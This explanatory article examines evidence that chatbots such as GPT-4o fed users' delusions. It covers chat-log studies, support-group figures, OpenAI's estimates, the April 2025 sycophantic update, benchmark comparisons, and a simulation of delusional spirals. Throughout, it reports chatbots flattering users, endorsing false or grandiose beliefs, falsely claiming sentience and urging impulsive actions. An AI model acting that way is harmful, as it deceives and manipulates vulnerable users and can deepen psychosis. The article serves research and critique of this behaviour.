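The largest set of published evidence about the conversations is the chat logs of 19 users, which contain 391,562 messages. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* used a language model to label each message according to 28 codes, such as whether the user expressed a delusion. Researchers checked 560 of the labels by hand, and the model agreed with the majority of the human raters 77.9% of the time. The model labeled 15.5% of users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as misrepresenting the chatbot as sentient.

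The users' beliefs were similar to those in Klee's article. Nine of the logs included discussions of AI sentience as a possible symptom of delusional thinking, and nine included new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. In four logs, the user felt they had supernatural powers. Every user treated the chatbot as sentient at some point.

The order of the messages suggests how users and chatbots influenced each other. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. The chatbot followed the user's lead but also added claims of its own, which is consistent with reinforcement and shaping. Conversations also went on more than 50% longer after messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Such claims may have kept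 people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have both written more and drawn more of these claims from the chatbot.

The researchers recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them, many through a support group, and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Some of the similarity between the logs therefore comes from this selection. The researchers also had no logs from equally heavy users who stayed well, so we can't tell whether the chatbots treated those users differently.

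### The Human Line Project

That support group was the Human Line Project, which also provides the figure people cite most often as evidence that chatbots harm healthy people. Irish Tech News, quoting a Guardian article of March 2026, reports that more than 60% of the group's members had no history of mental illness. The group had collected stories from 22 countries, including accounts of 15 suicides and 90 hospitalizations.

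Most people who join the group presumably already blame a chatbot. Someone with a long history of schizophrenia has another explanation for a new delusion, and so less reason to join. According to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026), the group's founder, Etienne Brisson, had a relative who went into hospital convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Brisson looked for similar stories on Reddit and messaged about 25 people in the first week. Around ten replied, and six of those cases involved a death or a hospitalization. Other members found the group through the press, and some are relatives of the person affected. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* adds that the group vets prospective members because defenders of AI trolled it early on.

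"No history of mental illness" can also mean different things, since someone who has never had psychosis may still have a psychiatric history. The Pulitzer Center describes Jim, who found the group through a news article after a crisis involving the chatbot Grok. He had never had psychosis or mania, but he had been diagnosed with ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder, and had briefly been addicted to heroin in his twenties.

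By contrast, when Morrin's team surveyed reports from the group's website, more than half of the people writing about themselves mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. Adding reports from relatives and others lowers the share to about 32%, which makes it seem that 68% had no history, but the form for those reports didn't ask about it. If the group based its own figure on similar forms, missing answers could account for much of that figure.

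### OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%

OpenAI has access to far more conversations than any outside researcher. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by then, so this comes to about 560,000 people a week.

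The figure of 560,000 is based on conversations flagged by OpenAI's system, and no clinician examines the people who wrote them. The system might flag a novelist, or a wife who pastes in her husband's strange messages. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it is right 99% of the time, then among a million people the test would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are ill, but it would also flag 9,999 who are healthy. OpenAI doesn't say how often its flags are right, and it warns that its estimates may change substantially.

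The system will also miss people. OpenAI classes "isolated delusions" as a less severe signal than psychosis or mania, so the 0.07% may leave out people like the mechanic, whose wife described grandiose beliefs but no wider breakdown.

We can infer even less about causes from the estimate, because it includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT and has no comparison group of non-users. It also isn't directly comparable to the incidence of psychosis, which counts only new cases, because OpenAI's figure includes people with long-standing illnesses and an unknown number of false alarms. The 0.07% is 70 people per 100,000 in a single week, while the incidence that Jongsma and colleagues found amounts to about half a person per 100,000 per week.

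Bergson and colleagues make a similar comparison when they write that their rate of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's figures, which also include an estimate that 0.01% of messages show such signs. Their rate is the share of patients in one hospital system whose notes described harmful chatbot use over more than three years. Because one number is a percentage of patients and the other is a percentage of messages, they could be close by coincidence.

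## Whether flattery by the model explains the cases

Klee's article came out six days after OpenAI began withdrawing the April update for excessive flattery. The timing suggested one explanation, that ChatGPT had told people they were special because it had been trained to please them. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. It includes praising users and agreeing with their false claims or unfounded fears.

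### How training on approval can produce sycophancy

After a language model has learned to predict text, it learns to imitate a large set of good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. Part of the score usually comes from human judgments. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which one they would choose.

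Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a small bias among raters can become a large one in the chatbot. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In the simplest case, where all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers another, their result comes to

odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β × reward gap)

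The reward gap is how much higher an agreeing answer scores than a correcting one, and β is how hard training pushes the model toward high rewards. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time when a user says something false, the reward model learns a gap of ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. If the chatbot agreed with the false statement in 30% of its answers before training, and β is 3, it will agree in 59% afterwards. If raters instead preferred corrections 60% of the time, agreement would fall to about 11%.

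Much depends on whether raters prefer agreement, and the evidence is mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined comparisons collected by the AI company Anthropic and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. But the reward model also favored truthful answers. Shapira and colleagues gave public reward models many questions in which the user leaned toward a mistake, each with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. Corrections earned the higher average score on most questions, and agreement did on roughly 30% to 40%.

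Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. In three sets of human comparisons, people preferred the more validating answer by margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user's claim was valid. But on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, the margin was 23.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships. For the same kind of claim, it was 3.4 points among crowdworkers who only played the part of the user.

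That difference fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. The support is weak, because the crowdworkers preferred validation slightly more than the Chatbot Arena voters did overall. But the conjecture is relevant to ChatGPT, where a thumbs-up comes from the person who asked.

### What went wrong with the April update

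OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April 2025) that it had focused too much on short-term feedback in the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) explained that the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and that each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

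Before release, automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The user trial had relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the new signal used, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass.

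OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company acknowledged that the update had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". This was OpenAI's own early assessment, and it included no estimate of how much each change contributed.

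### The update came too late to start these cases

The teacher's partner changed over four or five weeks, but the update was in use for about five days. Even if the change ended on the day Klee's article came out, it began by 6 April, 18 days before OpenAI started releasing the update.

The explanation fits Kat's husband even less well. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, so if Klee's dates are right, he changed before the model was available.

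The update may still have made the teacher's partner worse in late April, since he improved after going back to an earlier model. But if that model was the previous GPT-4o, he had been using it while most of the change happened. Switching models would then only weakly explain his improvement, and the teacher's arguments may have mattered more.

The dates are consistent with a broader claim, that GPT-4o was sycophantic both before and after the update. OpenAI wrote that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and complaints continued after the rollback. For *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, Noshin and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written between July and December 2025 on r/ChatGPT, the forum where the teacher had posted. One user described a friend with existing mental health problems who, after several months with ChatGPT,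 was sharing long AI-written texts about alternate realities and calling a mutual friend a prophet. About 2.6% of the discussion concerned delusions, by a count of keywords, but Noshin and Sultana had searched for words related to sycophancy, so the figure doesn't describe the forum as a whole. GPT-5 also replaced GPT-4o as the default model during this period, so some of the complaints may be about the newer model.

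### How GPT-4o and newer models did in tests

Direct tests are better evidence. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. Each conversation began with one of 14 messages about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies, delusions of grandeur and pseudoscience, and another language model played the user. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand for half the conversations, and the other half went through the API, the connection that software developers use. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviors, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, including pushing back.

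In ChatGPT, GPT-4o's score for harmful behavior was three times GPT-5's. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one instance of sycophancy per reply and was more likely to be sycophantic than to push back. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly early in a conversation and GPT-5 mostly near the end, when a user who was getting worse would need it more.

The API results are a reason for caution about all such tests, because GPT-4o's harmful score was nearly twice as high through the API as in ChatGPT. When an earlier project tested GPT-5 through the API in August 2025, the model showed about ten times more harmful than helpful behavior, and by October the ratio had roughly reversed. We therefore can't infer from a model's name how it behaved on a given date, and a later test of GPT-4o can't recreate what the teacher's partner was using in April 2025. Kirgis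 and colleagues also used few conversations and a simulated user, and they couldn't test the effect of memory.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) instead used 589 excerpts from real conversations, mostly of up to 20 messages, taken from the chat logs of 18 of the 19 users in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The tested model wrote its own reply to each user message, and another model judged whether that reply showed any of 16 behaviors. The table gives the share of replies that showed sycophantic behaviors, such as giving the user's ideas grand significance, and the share that showed delusional ones, such as endorsing a delusion.

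| Source of the replies | Sycophantic | Delusional |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat logs | 62.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 21% | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 21% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.9% | 12.8% |

GPT-4o did worse than both the older GPT-4 Turbo and the newer GPT-5.4, which supports the claim that it was unusually sycophantic for an OpenAI model. It did much better than the replies in the original logs, even though GPT-4o had written most of those. This is partly because the researchers had picked the most harmful excerpts, and a second attempt at the same reply will usually be less extreme. The original conversations may also have included memory or a system prompt that the test lacked.

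Newer models were not always better. Grok 4.20, without its reasoning mode, showed delusional behavior in 70% of replies. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed a personal bond with the user in 27.0% of replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the replies assessed for this, up from 25.0% in the original logs. Qwen3.5-9B, the least sycophantic model, did so in only 5.0%.

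GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4 were about equally sycophantic, but GPT-4 Turbo showed delusional behavior twice as often. Flattery and support for delusions are therefore at least partly separate problems, and other features of a chatbot may matter too.

### Memory, long conversations and mystical themes

ChatGPT's memory carries information about a user into later conversations. A user who starts a new chat may therefore not get a fresh opinion, and a persona such as the mechanic's Lumina could outlast a single conversation. OpenAI admitted that memory sometimes worsens the effects of sycophancy, but said it had no evidence that memory "broadly increases" it.

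Later experiments give more support to the idea that memory matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to get them to agree when they shouldn't. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points and a range of 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the profile and the user. However, the users were synthetic, and the profiles were clearer than the scattered facts a chatbot might remember about a real person.

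Klee considers long conversations common to all the cases. He told KQED that people were spending "hours and hours and hours" with the chatbot, and that OpenAI had acknowledged, after a wrongful-death suit in August 2025, that its safeguards weaken during long use. Moore and colleagues tested the effect of length by putting more of the original conversation in front of their excerpts. Each additional 100 messages raised delusional behavior by about 4 percentage points and expressions of a personal bond by about 6. With 350 more messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The added messages had no clear effect on sycophancy.

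Flattery also does not explain why so many of the stories sound alike. If ChatGPT only reflected each user's beliefs, a mechanic and a spiritualist on TikTok should not have received almost identical messages about awakening. Klee attributes the similarity to the models' training on religious texts and a great deal of fringe spiritual writing, which lets them discuss such subjects endlessly. Role-play may also contribute. Moore and colleagues could read the intermediate reasoning of one Qwen model, which often treated these conversations as fiction or metaphor. In one case, the reasoning was that the model should not claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" the user's love made it alive. A user who does not know that the reply is part of a story may take it literally.

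Finally, people usually talk to a chatbot alone, with no one present who might object. But someone who is becoming unwell may have already withdrawn from the people who would.

### How a perfect reasoner can be misled

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to study delusional spirals, long exchanges in which user and chatbot build on each other's statements until the user firmly holds an outlandish belief. Their simulated user is an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which means that she changes her confidence by exactly as much as the evidence warrants. She wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous and starts at 50% for each. In the simulation they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

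1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, such as news reports. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The chatbot reports one item. If it is impartial, it picks at random. If it is sycophantic, it gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and may make something up.
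4. The user adjusts her confidence on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

A report of danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (0.6 ÷ 0.4), so it multiplies her odds by 1.5. One such report raises her confidence that vaccines are dangerous from 50% to 60%, two raise it to 69%, and five to 88%. After 12 more reports of danger than of safety, her odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, and she is more than 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, which is false.

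Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users very rarely reached 99% confidence in the false belief with an impartial chatbot, but half did when every reply was sycophantic. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies misled significantly more users than an impartial one. A chatbot that made things up at random did less harm than one that made things up to please the user.

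A chatbot that says only true things can still mislead her by choosing which ones to report. When she says that vaccines are dangerous, the chatbot needs only one of its two items to point that way, and the chance of this is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. When she says they are safe, it reports danger only if both items do, which has a chance of 0.4² = 16%. If p is her confidence that vaccines are dangerous, the chance that the next report points to danger is

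0.64p + 0.16(1 − p) = 0.16 + 0.48p

This is more than one half once p is above about 71%. Below that point, the reports tend to lead her back to the truth. Above it, she states the false belief so often, and receives so much support for it, that she tends to move further from the truth. Three misleading reports at the start would take her to 77%.

In another version, the user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. She spirals much less often, but a chatbot that makes things up still misleads her more than an impartial one if 10% to 50% of its replies are sycophantic. If it flatters her much more often than that, she notices and discounts what it says. Sycophancy is harder for her to detect when the chatbot selects true statements than when it makes things up.

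The simulation shows that a spiral does not require bad reasoning, but its assumptions limit how well it applies to Klee's cases. The chatbot is the user's only source of evidence, so no spouse or doctor can contradict it. The user also starts out 50% sure of the belief, and few people would be that sure they were the messiah. Someone who began at one in a million would need 46 more confirming reports than contrary ones to reach 99%, and would almost never state the belief for the chatbot to confirm. The simulation therefore explains the growth of a suspicion much better than its origin. Its user also always responds to evidence, so 12 contrary reports would take her from near certainty back to 50%, whereas a delusion is by definition harder to reverse with evidence.

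### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and allow problems with a model's behavior to block a release, even when user trials looked good. In October 2025 it announced that it had updated its rules for model behavior to state explicitly that ChatGPT should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that might be related to mental distress. It also said ChatGPT now suggested breaks during long sessions and moved sensitive conversations to safer models.

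OpenAI reported that clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. That improvement may help explain why GPT-5's behavior reversed between August and October in the API tests. But OpenAI wrote the standards itself, and the clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

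The October changes did not solve the problem of danger that builds up slowly, as it did over the weeks in which the teacher's partner changed. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes an update meant to help ChatGPT detect subtle signs of risk as they emerge over time.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o itself from ChatGPT in August 2025, then brought it back for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some of those users told the company that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to developers. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models offered the warmth and creative help people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o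 each day. It did not give sycophancy or delusions as a reason.
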